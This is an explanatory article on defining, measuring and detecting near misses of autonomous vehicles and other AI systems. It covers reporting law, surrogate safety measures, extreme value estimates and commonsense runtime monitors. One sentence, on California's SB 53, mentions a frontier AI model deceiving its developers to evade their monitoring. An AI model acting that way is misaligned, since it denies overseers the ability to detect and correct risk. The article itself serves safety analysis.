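| **EU AI Act** | Not a serious incident | Not a serious incident | Not a serious incident |

The automatic brake causes the most disagreement. It would have worked just as well if the pedestrian had been one step further on, so a slight shift would not have led to injury. It is also unclear whether a car's own brake counts as an environmental factor.

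### What remains unsettled

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions that regulators and databases use. The open problems they list include how to distinguish an incident from a near miss, and whether events that could have caused harm but didn't should count as incidents.

The definition of a near miss affects what companies have to report. The AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, but does not require them to report near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if no harm has followed. Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treat near misses as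 incidents and argue for mandatory reporting of both. This would create more work for the people who write and read the reports.

Another open problem is whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or several. Uber's software missed at least six red lights, but the database has a single entry for them. Grouping repeats this way is reasonable for a catalogue of problems, but the number of entries can't then be used to calculate a failure rate.

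Industries with a longer history of accidents have learned to collect reports of near misses. In 1974 an airliner crashed on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that another airline had a similar near miss earlier and warned its own pilots, but not other airlines. Since 1976 US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report close calls confidentially to a national system. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

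Without a system for reporting them, near misses can easily go unrecorded because there is no victim to complain. The filmed case of a self-driving Uber running a red light became public because a taxi with a camera happened to be waiting at the same light.

### A working definition

To count near misses consistently, investigators need to replace "slight" with numbers. An episode is a near miss if it meets all of these conditions:

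- It reached a hazardous state but ended without harm.
- Some change in circumstances would have brought harm, even though the system made the same decision.
- The change affects one item on a list written in advance, such as when someone arrived, where a person or vehicle was, or how quickly another person reacted.
- The change is no larger than the size stated for that item, such as two seconds or one metre.

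Let *d* be the system's decision, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ the circumstances on the list, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the largest change allowed in each. Let *H*(*d*, *c*) be 1 if the decision leads to harm in those circumstances and 0 if it doesn't. An episode that reached a hazardous state is a near miss if *H*(*d*, *c*) = 0 and changing one circumstance *c*ᵢ to a new value *c*ᵢ′, with |*c*ᵢ′ − *c*ᵢ| ≤ *s*ᵢ, would make *H* equal 1 if everything else started out the same.

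The decision has to stay fixed because the software could always have made a worse one. Otherwise, an uneventful trip would count as a near miss because the car might have swerved into a wall.

When the scene is changed to test for a near miss, only the decision under review stays fixed, and the rest of the system responds as it would have. A car that missed a red light might still have braked if a pedestrian had stepped out a second earlier. The company can check by replaying the changed scene through its software. An outsider who has only a video usually has to assume that the car would have kept to its path, and so may count too many near misses.

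The definition also doesn't require the decision to be a bad one. A car that overtakes a cyclist with the legal clearance could meet all the conditions if the list allows the cyclist to wobble far enough. An evaluator who wants to count near misses caused by commonsense failures has to check separately whether ordinary people would reject the decision.

### How the list and the sizes change the verdict

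In a hypothetical case, a driverless taxi runs a red light and would not have braked for anyone in its way. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second reaches the taxi's path 1.5 seconds after the taxi has cleared it. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second on the cross street has a green light, but brakes and stops 2 metres short of the taxi's side as it passes.

| What may change | Largest change allowed | Near miss? |
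|---|---|---|
| When the pedestrian set off | 1 second | No |
| When the pedestrian set off | 2 seconds | Yes |
| Where the pedestrian started | 1 metre | No |
| Where the pedestrian started | 3 metres | Yes |
| When the cyclist began to brake | 0.25 seconds | No |
| When the cyclist began to brake | 0.5 seconds | Yes |

The pedestrian was 2.1 metres from the taxi's path when the taxi cleared it (1.5 seconds at 1.4 metres per second), so the pedestrian could have started one metre closer and still been safe. If the cyclist had braked half a second later, she would have travelled another 2.5 metres and hit the taxi. An investigator whose list included only pedestrians would not consider the cyclist.

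Whether an event counts as a near miss also depends on whether changes can be combined. If the pedestrian had set off one second earlier and started one metre closer, she would have arrived about 1.7 seconds sooner, while the taxi was still there. Neither change alone would have been enough. The working definition allows only one change at a time because, if a long list of changes could be combined freely, almost any drive through a city would count as a near miss.

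The sizes should reflect how much each circumstance ordinarily varies. People often set off from a kerb a second or two earlier or later, so two seconds is a sensible allowance for a pedestrian. Ten seconds would make nearly every red light on a busy street a near miss. As with the threshold for rejecting an action, investigators need to fix the sizes in advance. They should publish the list and sizes with the count so that readers can compare one company's count with another's.

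A yes-or-no verdict also treats a gap of 1.9 seconds like one of 0.1 seconds, so researchers use numerical measures of closeness as well.

### Masked errors

Suppose a car's software fails to detect a pedestrian waiting at the right-hand corner of a junction. The car's planned route turns left and never comes within 15 metres of her. The software has made a serious error, but she was never in danger. This is a masked error, meaning an error that never led to a hazardous state because something else, in this case the route, happened to make it harmless.

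This case isn't a near miss, because harm would have required the car to take a different route, which is the system's own decision, or the pedestrian to be 15 metres from where she stood. If the car had passed within half a metre of her, the same error could have produced a near miss with an allowance of one metre.

In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) makes a related distinction between errors and failures. A program that writes to an unused memory location has made only an error, but if it overwrites a value that a safety-critical process needs, that is a failure. Gilpin also describes a driver who glides through a stop sign when nobody is around. She doesn't call this a failure, because it had no consequences, but says it should be recorded so that it doesn't happen again somewhere critical. Her definition of failure is therefore narrower than that of commonsense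 failure, which doesn't depend on consequences.

Masked errors help measure how often software goes wrong, but not how often people come close to injury. Suppose a car's software misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and one in 50 of those missed is close enough to the car's path for a near miss. That makes one near miss per 50,000 pedestrians. If the cars move to narrower streets, where one in 10 of the missed pedestrians is that close, the rate rises to one per 10,000 because the surroundings mask fewer errors, even though the software misses pedestrians no more often than before.

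A company can reduce its near misses by choosing quieter routes, without fixing anything. Anyone judging by near misses alone would then think the software had improved.

### Luck and safeguards

Some episodes end well because a safeguard worked. A safeguard is something a system's makers or operators put in place to prevent harm and can expect to work again, such as an automatic brake or a trained safety driver. If an episode ends well for any other reason, that is luck, even when the reason is somebody's skill.

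A San Francisco cafe owner said he had seen one of Uber's self-driving cars accelerate into a junction on a red light. A driver who had the green light had to "slam the brakes", according to a Guardian story republished by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. Consumer Watchdog's *Witness Saw Uber Robot Car Drive Through Red Light* places this well before the December launch, so it was a different episode from the filmed one. If the cafe owner was right, the other driver's alertness prevented a crash, which was lucky for Uber because it had no control over who was coming the other way.

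People disagree about whether an accident prevented by a safeguard is a near miss or a success. One reason to call it a near miss is that something had already gone wrong, and the safeguard may not work next time. Suppose an automatic brake works in 99 of every 100 emergencies. A fleet that needs it 10 times a year would average one crash per decade. If a software update makes the cars need it 100 times a year, the fleet would average one crash per year. A company that records every rescue as a success may not notice that its cars need the brake more often until one of them crashes.

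Several safeguards can also fail before the last one prevents a disaster. In 1961 a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. On one of them, only one of the four safety mechanisms, a switch, still prevented a nuclear explosion. Few people would call that a success, even though the switch worked.

Engineers add safeguards because they expect mistakes, so a system that catches its own mistakes with room to spare is working as intended. If every rescue counted as a near miss, a car that braked early and often would look more dangerous than one that braked late, and companies would have a reason to make their safeguards less sensitive. The few episodes that came within centimetres of a collision would also be hard to find among thousands of routine ones.

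Under the working definition, an episode is a near miss if a small change in circumstances would have led to harm even with the safeguard switched on. Suppose an automatic brake stops a car 10 centimetres short of a pedestrian. This is a near miss, because a slightly later response would have injured her. It would not be one if the car had stopped 10 metres short, since a small change would still have left her unhurt.

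By this test, the F-16 with the unconscious pilot is a borderline case. The jet had been falling at an average of more than 900 feet per second and had less than 3,000 feet left. At that rate, a delay of a little over three seconds would have used up the remaining height. The rescue is a near miss if the list allows a four-second delay, but not if it allows only two seconds.

This test doesn't measure how often a system depends on its safeguards, so companies should also count every rescue, even those with a wide safety margin. A rising number of rescues is a warning even if none of them is a near miss.

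### Four cases

Accounts of the filmed Uber run differ on where the pedestrian was, and neither gives a distance from the car. Hoodline (2016) reported that a pedestrian was in the crosswalk as the car ran the light, while Business Insider described one stepping into it. Allowing two seconds for timing and assuming that the car would not have braked, the run was a near miss if the pedestrian was walking towards the car's path and was within 2.8 metres of it, the distance a person covers in two seconds at 1.4 metres per second. Somebody standing at the far kerb of a wide street would have been too far away. An investigator would have to measure the distance from the video.

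The Uber case also raises the question of whose decision to hold fixed. In a statement quoted by Axios (2017), Uber said its operator had time to intervene but took over only after the car had crossed the stop line, then "manually proceeded through the protected crosswalk". If that is accurate, the software ran the light and the operator drove the car over the crossing. An investigator studying only the software should hold fixed the decision to cross the line and treat the operator's reaction as a circumstance. For the pedestrian, the operator and the software were parts of the same service, and neither stopped the car.

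At the T-junction that Fu and colleagues describe, the pedestrian escaped because the test driver took over, which counts as a safeguard because taking over is a test driver's job. Whether it was also a near miss depends on how much time was left. The 62 potentially dangerous scenes they counted in their videos include both rescues by the driver and lucky escapes that depended on other road users. A company that plans to remove its drivers needs separate figures for the two, because it will need a new safeguard for every scene in which the driver prevented harm.

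In Austin, a Waymo drove past a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. If the student had been a second or two slower, the car might have been driving at them. This is therefore probably a near miss with an allowance of two seconds, unless the car would have waited for a student directly in front of it, which Waymo could check by replaying the scene. When a car passed a bus with no child nearby, the same allowance would not have put anyone in its path. So not all of the school district's 19 violations are near misses, even though each broke the same law.

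The San Antonio flood was not a near miss, because it damaged the taxi. OSHA's definition excludes it for the same reason, and under the OECD's definition it is an incident. But the outcome could easily have been worse, since Waymo's taxis carry passengers for much of the day and this one happened to be empty. If the investigator counts only injuries as harm and puts "a passenger was on board" on the list, the flood becomes a near miss. The investigator can't judge how small a yes-or-no change like this is, and so has to decide whether to allow it at all. It seems reasonable to allow it for a taxi, but not for a delivery robot that never carries anyone.

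### Winston's near miss

An older meaning of "near miss" in machine learning, unrelated to harm, is an example that fails to fit a concept because of one small difference. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the term this way in his 1970 doctoral thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*.

Winston's program learned concepts such as "arch" from drawings of toy blocks. A teacher first showed it an arch, which it described as two upright blocks supporting a third. The teacher then showed it the same blocks with the uprights touching and labeled this "not an arch". Since the gap was the only important difference, the program concluded that the uprights must not touch. From another near miss, with the third block lying on the ground, it learned that the uprights must support the third block. If an example had differed in five ways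 at once, the program could not have determined which difference mattered.

In both meanings, a small change would reverse the result. A near miss in safety is an event that would have caused harm in slightly different circumstances, while a near miss in Winston's sense is an example that would belong to a category if it were slightly different.

The label "nearMiss" in Gilpin's thesis is easy to misread. Gilpin simulated the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. The car's software had classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. In the simulation, a monitor checked whether these labels made sense together and produced a list of three-part statements, including "(all_labels, notProperty, nearMiss)".

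This statement probably means that the labels were too different to be near misses of one another. In its plain-English output, the monitor found no commonsense support for any similarity between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, except that they can be in the same place. "Bicycle" and "motorcycle" might have been similar enough to count. A safety analyst might instead take the statement to mean that the episode was not a near miss. That is true, since the pedestrian died, but the monitor evaluates the labels without knowing how the episode will end.

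Another experiment in the same chapter supports this reading. Gilpin changed the recorded sizes of objects in a set of driving data by up to two standard deviations. She wanted sizes that were wrong but not "clearly wrong", and she called them near misses, citing Winston's thesis. A car recorded as slightly too wide is a near miss in that sense even if it is parked on an empty street.

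## Measuring how close a near miss came to harm

Traffic researchers use surrogate safety measures to estimate how close an episode came to harm. They calculate these numbers from the positions and speeds of road users, and study them in place of crashes because a single junction or fleet usually has too few crashes to learn much from.

### Time and braking

Time to collision is the time left until two road users hit each other if both keep their current speed and direction. When one is straight ahead of the other, the formula is:

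time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

Required deceleration is the gentlest steady braking that would avert the collision, a definition that *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting traffic conflicts, also uses. For a stationary obstacle:

required deceleration = speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

If the obstacle is moving away at a steady speed, the calculation uses the closing speed instead of the vehicle's own speed. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) towards a stopped lorry.

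| Gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 30 ÷ 15 = 2.0 s | 225 ÷ 60 = 3.75 m/s² |
| 20 m | 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33 s | 225 ÷ 40 ≈ 5.6 m/s² |

The car covers those 10 metres in two-thirds of a second, and in that time the braking it needs to avoid hitting the lorry rises by half, to 5.6 m/s². Most cars can brake that hard on a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², the car will hit the lorry unless it steers around it.

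The two measures can rank the same events differently. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 60 metres from an obstacle, also has 2.0 seconds to collision, but it must brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop in time, twice as hard as the slower car.

Time to collision has no value if the road users are not on course to hit each other, even if they pass very close. For crossing paths, researchers use post-encroachment time, the time between the first road user leaving the shared patch of road and the second arriving there:

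post-encroachment time = second user's arrival − first user's departure

If a taxi clears a crossing and a pedestrian reaches its path 1.5 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.5 seconds. But if the pedestrian steps towards the taxi and jumps back before reaching its path, the encounter has no post-encroachment time. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) could calculate post-encroachment time only for participants who crossed in front of the vehicle, and time to collision only when there was a collision course.

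Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that post-encroachment time also comes too late for a warning, because it can't be measured until the second road user has arrived. A runtime detector can use time to collision or required deceleration while a collision can still be prevented.

### Turning measurements into a count

Researchers usually count an encounter as a near miss if its lowest time to collision falls below a threshold. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for time to collision and up to 6 seconds for post-encroachment time. Six seconds is a loose threshold, since a pedestrian can walk more than eight metres in that time.

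The choice of threshold can decide which of two fleets looks safer. Suppose that each of two fleets has ten encounters, with these lowest times to collision in seconds:

- Fleet A: 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.5
- Fleet B: 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.6, 3.1

| Threshold | Near misses, fleet A | Near misses, fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 3 | 1 |
| 1.5 s | 4 | 3 |
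| 2.0 s | 5 | 8 |

Fleet A has more very close encounters, and fleet B has more moderately close ones. A reader can see this from all twenty numbers but not from a single row of the table.

Insurers and fleet owners often count hard braking instead, because a phone can record it. The count includes both careless drivers who braked late and drivers who braked well in an emergency. *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment* (Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues, 2024) showed the difference with three drives in a simulator. In one, the driver braked gently behind two stopped buses. In another, he braked for the same buses at the last moment. In the third, he braked hard because a bus came out from behind a wall.

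The researchers then replayed the recordings through Openpilot, an open-source driving system, and compared the speed it would have driven with the driver's. In the drive where he braked late, Openpilot would have slowed down well before he did, but it reacted to the hidden bus at about the same time as he did. Three drives by one of the researchers can only illustrate the method.

### A flooded road has nothing to hit

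A car driving towards floodwater on an empty road is not about to collide with anything, so its time to collision has no value. It has no post-encroachment time either, because nobody else is crossing its path. These measures could therefore have recorded no near misses for the San Antonio taxi before the current swept it away.

An investigator could write down a safety condition and measure how far the car is from breaking it. This is more general than treating the edge of the water as a wall and calculating the deceleration needed to stop before it. That calculation works for a flood, but it would also count driving safely through a puddle as a collision.

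Engineers often write such conditions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. One example, from *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), is that the distance to another car must never drop below 2 metres. The signed distance to the condition, which the field calls robustness, is positive if the car met the condition and negative if it didn't. A car that came within 2.3 metres scores 0.3 metres, and one that came within 1.5 metres scores −0.5 metres. A few rules are enough to score complicated conditions:

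- "The quantity is at least *c*" scores the quantity minus *c*.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "at some point" takes the highest.
- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the higher.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's score.

*Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) explains that the closer the score is to zero, the smaller the change that would reverse the verdict. The working definition of a near miss uses the same idea.

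### The last point at which the car can stop

For the flood, a sensible condition is that the car must always have enough room to stop before the water. Its score at each moment is:

margin = distance to the water − speed² ÷ (2 × available braking)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second on a wet road, with 5 m/s² of braking available, needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least that far from the water. At 30 metres from the water, its margin is 7.5 metres. At 20 metres, the margin is −2.5 metres, and the car will enter the water however hard it brakes.

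Dividing the margin by the speed gives the time left before the car has to start braking, which is half a second here. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this measure as time to brake. The car actually has less time, because its computer and brakes take a moment to respond. A delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 4.5 of the 7.5 metres.

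Waymo's recall concerned cars that may slow for floodwater without stopping. With invented numbers, such a car might approach the water like this:

| Distance to the water | Speed | Room needed to stop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 7.5 m |
| 2.5 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 0 m |
| 0 m | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | −2.5 m |

Slowing down moves the last point where the car can brake in time from 22.5 metres before the water to 2.5 metres. This gives the car more time to make the right decision, but it doesn't keep the car out of the flood. A detector that used only the margin wouldn't raise an alert until the car was very near the water, because at a given speed and distance the margin is the same whether the car is about to stop or about to drive in.

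A negative margin means the car has reached a hazardous state, but harm depends on the depth of the water. Suppose the car can safely cross up to 25 centimetres of water, and the water is 20 centimetres deep. The car has broken the stopping condition but met the depth condition with 5 centimetres to spare. If the investigator's list allows the depth to vary by 10 centimetres, this was a near miss.

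Engineers can combine the two conditions in one rule that requires, at every moment, either that the water ahead is shallow enough to cross or that the car can still stop. This lets the car drive through puddles. To score the rule, they have to put centimetres of depth and metres of road on one scale. They could divide each margin by the largest change that the near-miss list allows for it. A margin of 5 centimetres with an allowance of 10 centimetres then becomes 0.5, and any score between 0 and 1 is within the allowance. A different scale would change the size of the score but not its sign.

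A car that stops at every puddle and stays there satisfies the combined rule. Engineers who also want to detect excess caution need another rule, such as "if the water is shallow, drive on within ten seconds".

Accurate scores also require accurate inputs. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) warns that an inaccurate score for one part of a condition makes the overall score inaccurate. If brown water is 60 centimetres deep but the car's software estimates 10, the software calculates a safe margin of 15 centimetres. An investigator who measures the water afterwards would calculate a margin of −35 centimetres. A runtime detector that relies on the software's estimate would make the same mistake.

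Because "always" takes the lowest score, a car that was too close for an instant can score the same as one that was too close for ten seconds. Some researchers average over time instead. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) compares several such versions, each with different properties. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if both teams used the same version.

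### Conditions that nobody has written down

We can measure how close a system came to a harmful condition only if someone has specified that condition. Commonsense failures often involve a rule that is easy to write, but only after an accident has shown that it is missing. For example, before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, its engineers had apparently not programmed it to stay put after hitting someone who then disappeared from view.

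Some conditions are also hard to measure on a scale. The missing pedestrian is either accounted for or not, so the score can only be yes or no. "Don't do anything that would alarm a sensible passenger" is a good summary of what people want from a driverless taxi, but no sensor measures it and nobody knows where to set the limit.

Investigators can ask people to rate such episodes instead. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) reports that researchers rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a large study of American drivers by hand, using a fixed protocol. Ratings can rank episodes from mild to severe, but they can't show where the last stopping point was or how much deeper the water would have had to be to cause harm.

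### Whether near misses predict harm

Companies and regulators count near misses largely because there are many more of them than injuries. They hope a fleet with fewer near misses will also injure fewer people. That follows only if near misses and injuries have the same causes, the ratio between them stays roughly constant, and everyone counts near misses the same way.

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied more than 75,000 accident reports. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Frank Bird revised the figures in 1966, using 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies. For each serious injury, he found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damage and 600 near misses. People usually draw these ratios as a triangle with serious injuries at the top, and many safety managers concluded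 that reducing the number of incidents at the base would also reduce the number of serious injuries.

Heinrich's original files have disappeared, so nobody can check his figures. The ratio also varies widely between kinds of work. A 1991 study of confined spaces, such as tanks and sewers, found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Anderson and Denkl argued in 2010 that Heinrich's ratio held only for large datasets covering a broad range of activities. They wrote that minor accidents in the oil and gas industry had fallen significantly, but that deaths had stopped falling five to eight years earlier. They blamed managers' focus on frequent, minor accidents rather than rare, serious ones.

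#### The same causes

The oil and gas figures make sense if minor accidents and deaths have different causes. Better gloves, for example, prevent cut fingers but not explosions. For driverless cars, a close pass and a collision at a junction may well share a cause, because a car that misjudges the gap slightly more will hit someone. But the number of close passes at junctions is little help in predicting whether the same car will stop for deep water. Near misses are better evidence about harm when investigators count them separately for each failure mode.

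Commonsense failures may also produce fewer of the signs that researchers look for, such as hard braking. A human driver who notices a hazard late usually brakes hard. An autonomous car is unlikely to do so if its software has selected a path through floodwater, so a dangerous decision can leave no hard braking in the driving data.

#### A stable ratio

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compares hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Google's navigation through Android Auto in September 2025, and the crash data covered ten years. The study recorded hard braking on 18 times as many stretches as had reported crashes, which is the measure's main advantage.

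Roads with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states, even after the researchers adjusted for road type, lanes and ramps. The link was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking would have about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California.

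The ratio also differed between road types. The study's averages give roughly 4,000 hard-braking events per crash on California's local roads and 600 on its controlled-access highways. The published braking rates are heavily rounded, but rounding alone can't explain a gap that large. A fleet of average drivers that moved from local roads to these highways would brake hard about 90 percent less often per mile, while its crash rate would fall by only a third. Someone who judged the fleet's safety by its braking would greatly overestimate the improvement.

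These results support using hard braking to find dangerous roads. One freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area had a hard-braking rate more than 70 times the average for California freeways, and more than 80 crashes in ten years. But the study compares roads rather than drivers or cars, and people were driving the cars, so it can't show whether a driverless fleet that brakes hard less often is safer.

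Other evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Farah and Azevedo (2017) cite an earlier study of junctions with traffic lights in which the number of conflicts accounted for 70 to 77 percent of the variation in crashes, though they warn that the ratio between conflicts and crashes is hard to keep stable. The study that rated 2,000 near-crashes by hand concluded that they could stand in for crashes of moderate and high severity. Extreme crashes, the ones people most want to predict, still needed more work, according to the study.

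#### Consistent counting

Systems that use the same threshold can still produce different counts. Salah and colleagues report that straight-line time to collision can differ by about 20 percent from versions that account for each vehicle's shape and direction, including for values below 1.5 seconds. With a 1.5-second threshold, an error of that size can change a reading from 1.4 seconds to 1.7 and exclude the encounter from the count. Tracking software is also most likely to lose or confuse road users when they are close together and negotiating who goes first, which is when near misses happen.

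The number of near misses that people report tends to rise when safety improves. A company that encourages its staff to report near misses will record more of them than one that punishes mistakes, even if the first company is safer.

### Estimating crashes from the closest encounters

Researchers can avoid assuming a fixed ratio by using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from ordinary high water. They record how close each encounter came and fit a curve to the closest ones, which doesn't require any crashes. They then extend the curve to the point of collision.

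In one common version, they keep only encounters with a time to collision below a threshold *h*. The estimated probability that such an encounter is a crash, meaning that its time to collision reaches zero, is:

*p* = (1 + *ξh*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* describes how spread out the close encounters are, and *ξ* describes how quickly the curve thins out towards zero. If *ξ* is negative, the curve ends at some point, and if it ends before reaching zero, the estimated probability of a crash is zero. Multiplying *p* by the number of close encounters in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

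Suppose a junction has 2,000 encounters a year below 1.5 seconds, and *σ* is 0.4.

| *ξ* | Probability of a crash per close encounter | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1 in 110 | 18 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,024 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.03 |

A small difference in *ξ* separates a junction with a crash every six months from one with a crash every 33 years, and *ξ* is hard to estimate that precisely. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) reports five simulations of an hour of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, England. At one junction, the estimates of *ξ* ranged from −0.42 to −0.04.

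Their simulated drivers came from a machine learning model trained on real traffic. When the researchers made a prediction from each run and averaged the predictions, the crash rates for all five junctions fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the real rates. When they pooled the five runs before fitting the curve, the predictions for only three junctions did. At one junction, pooling cut the prediction from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. A standard rule-based traffic simulator, which they had not adjusted to the junctions, gave no useful predictions.

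The success of the averaged predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. Each junction had one to eight recorded crashes in three years, so the confidence intervals were wide. Where the real rate was one crash a year, any prediction from 0.21 to 2.92 counted as correct. The researchers also simulated the weekday morning rush and scaled the result up to the whole year, which would normally overstate the number of crashes.

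*Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) tested the method at nine junctions in Dhaka, Bangladesh, using post-encroachment time. The junctions had 36 pedestrian crashes in five years, and the seven models estimated 0, 26, 41, 79, 137, 566 and 698. The model that fitted the encounter data best was also the closest, at 41, but only with a new formula that allows for pedestrians' habit of crossing through small gaps. With the usual formula, the same model estimated 388,392 crashes. The researchers chose a setting in the new formula themselves and advise others to adjust it for each location, so its success in Dhaka doesn't show that it would work somewhere without crash records to check it against.

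Extreme value estimates also leave out danger that never shows up as a close encounter. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that when one car follows another, states that are not conflicts never enter the part of the curve that researchers extend. A car driving towards a flood on an empty road would add nothing to an estimate based on time to collision.

Researchers could instead fit the curve to the margin for stopping before water. This would help estimate how often a car brakes too late to stop, but not how often it drives on without trying to stop. Suppose a car has stopped for deep water 1,000 times, always with at least 5 metres to spare. A curve fitted to those margins might put the chance of entering the water close to zero. But if the software misclassifies one kind of flood as safe to cross, the car will drive into the first one it encounters, and the 1,000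 stops would have given no warning.

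## How detectors look for commonsense failures at runtime

To catch a failure that past driving gave no sign of, a detector has to check each decision as the car makes it. Researchers have built detectors that compare the decision with stored everyday facts, the behaviour of other drivers, or patterns that neural networks learn from earlier runs.

### Checking a description against everyday facts

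Gilpin developed the reasonableness monitor for parts of a machine that engineers can't look inside, such as a neural network or a supplier's proprietary software. The monitor uses only the part's output, which for a vision system is a short description of the scene.

The everyday facts come from ConceptNet, a free database that connects words and phrases through relations such as "is a". The monitor also uses a small set of basic physical actions, such as moving, grasping and propelling, from the AI researcher Roger Schank, who proposed them as a way to represent what verbs mean in any language. Given the description "a mailbox crosses the street", the monitor works like this:

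1. A parser splits the sentence into an actor (the mailbox), a verb (crosses) and an object (the street).
2. The monitor searches ConceptNet for the shortest chain of "is a" links from the verb to a word that stands for one of the basic actions. "Cross" leads to "move".
3. It looks up the actor and the object in the same way and puts each into a broad category, such as person, animal, plant, vehicle, weather or object. A mailbox is an object.
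4. It checks the constraints on the action. People, animals and vehicles can move by themselves, but objects can't, so the monitor rejects the description.
5. It writes an explanation. For a moving laptop, the explanation begins: "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own."

The monitor accepts a description of a mailbox crossing the street in a hurricane. The parser finds the phrase "in a hurricane", and the basic action changes from moving to propelling, because weather can push an object. Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand as conditions with this effect. A landslide can also move a mailbox, but it isn't on the list, so the monitor would get that case right only if ConceptNet linked "landslide" to a suitable category.

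The monitor also accepted "a hamburger crossing the street", with the explanation that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. ConceptNet had linked "hamburger" to "food" and "food" to "animal". The rule about what can move was correct, but the monitor applied it to a false premise.

To test the monitor, Gilpin wrote 50 reasonable descriptions and 50 unreasonable ones. The monitor accepted 8 of the unreasonable descriptions, a recall of 84 percent, and rejected 10 of the reasonable ones, a false alarm rate of 20 percent. She traced 14 of the 18 errors to ConceptNet and the other 4 to the parser, so better facts would have helped more than better rules.

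Gilpin did not test the monitor on captions written by software. She points out that a wrong caption is often reasonable, like the one that labeled a postbox as an adult.

A second version of the monitor checks a car's plans instead of its descriptions. A script searched the Massachusetts driving handbook for sentences containing words such as "if" and "because" and turned them into 221 rules, which Gilpin cut to 90. The monitor correctly judged all 24 possible combinations of four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or none), three motions (forward, turn or stop), and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. This test confirms that the rules work as written, but it does not show how the monitor would handle a situation outside them, such as water on the road.

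Gilpin also asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate 40 of the explanations from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were. The average was 3.94. This score measures persuasiveness rather than accuracy, and when the verdict is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes readers less likely to notice.

Of the detectors in this section, the reasonableness monitor comes closest to checking for common sense. It needs no examples of failure, and it can reject a description that is entirely new. But most of its constraints for descriptions concern what can physically act on what, rather than whether an action is wise. It accepts "A car drives into a river" because a car can move. It would have flagged the San Antonio taxi only if someone had added a rule about deep water, and anyone who had thought of that rule could have put it in the driving software instead.

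### Reconciling cameras, lidar and controls

A car has several sources of information, and they may disagree. Gilpin's larger design puts a reasonableness monitor on each of three parts: vision, lidar, and "tactics", which covers braking, steering and power. A program called the synthesizer compares the three monitors' explanations and decides which part's output to discount. It follows a list of priorities. Passenger safety is at the top and is the only priority Gilpin implemented.

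Under that priority, the synthesizer looks for threats. An object *x* is a threat in state *s* if it is moving, near the car and large:

threat(*x*, *s*) ⇔ moving(*x*, *s*) ∧ near(*x*, *s*) ∧ large(*x*, *s*)

The passenger is safe if the car keeps roughly the same speed and direction from one state to the next and neither state contains a threat.

Gilpin tested this on her simulation of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The vision monitor flagged the pedestrian's changing labels as unreasonable and recommended discounting them. The lidar monitor reported a large moving object that the car should avoid. The tactics monitor did not flag driving fast in a straight line. The synthesizer determined that the lidar object met all three conditions for a threat and recommended that the car "veer and slow down".

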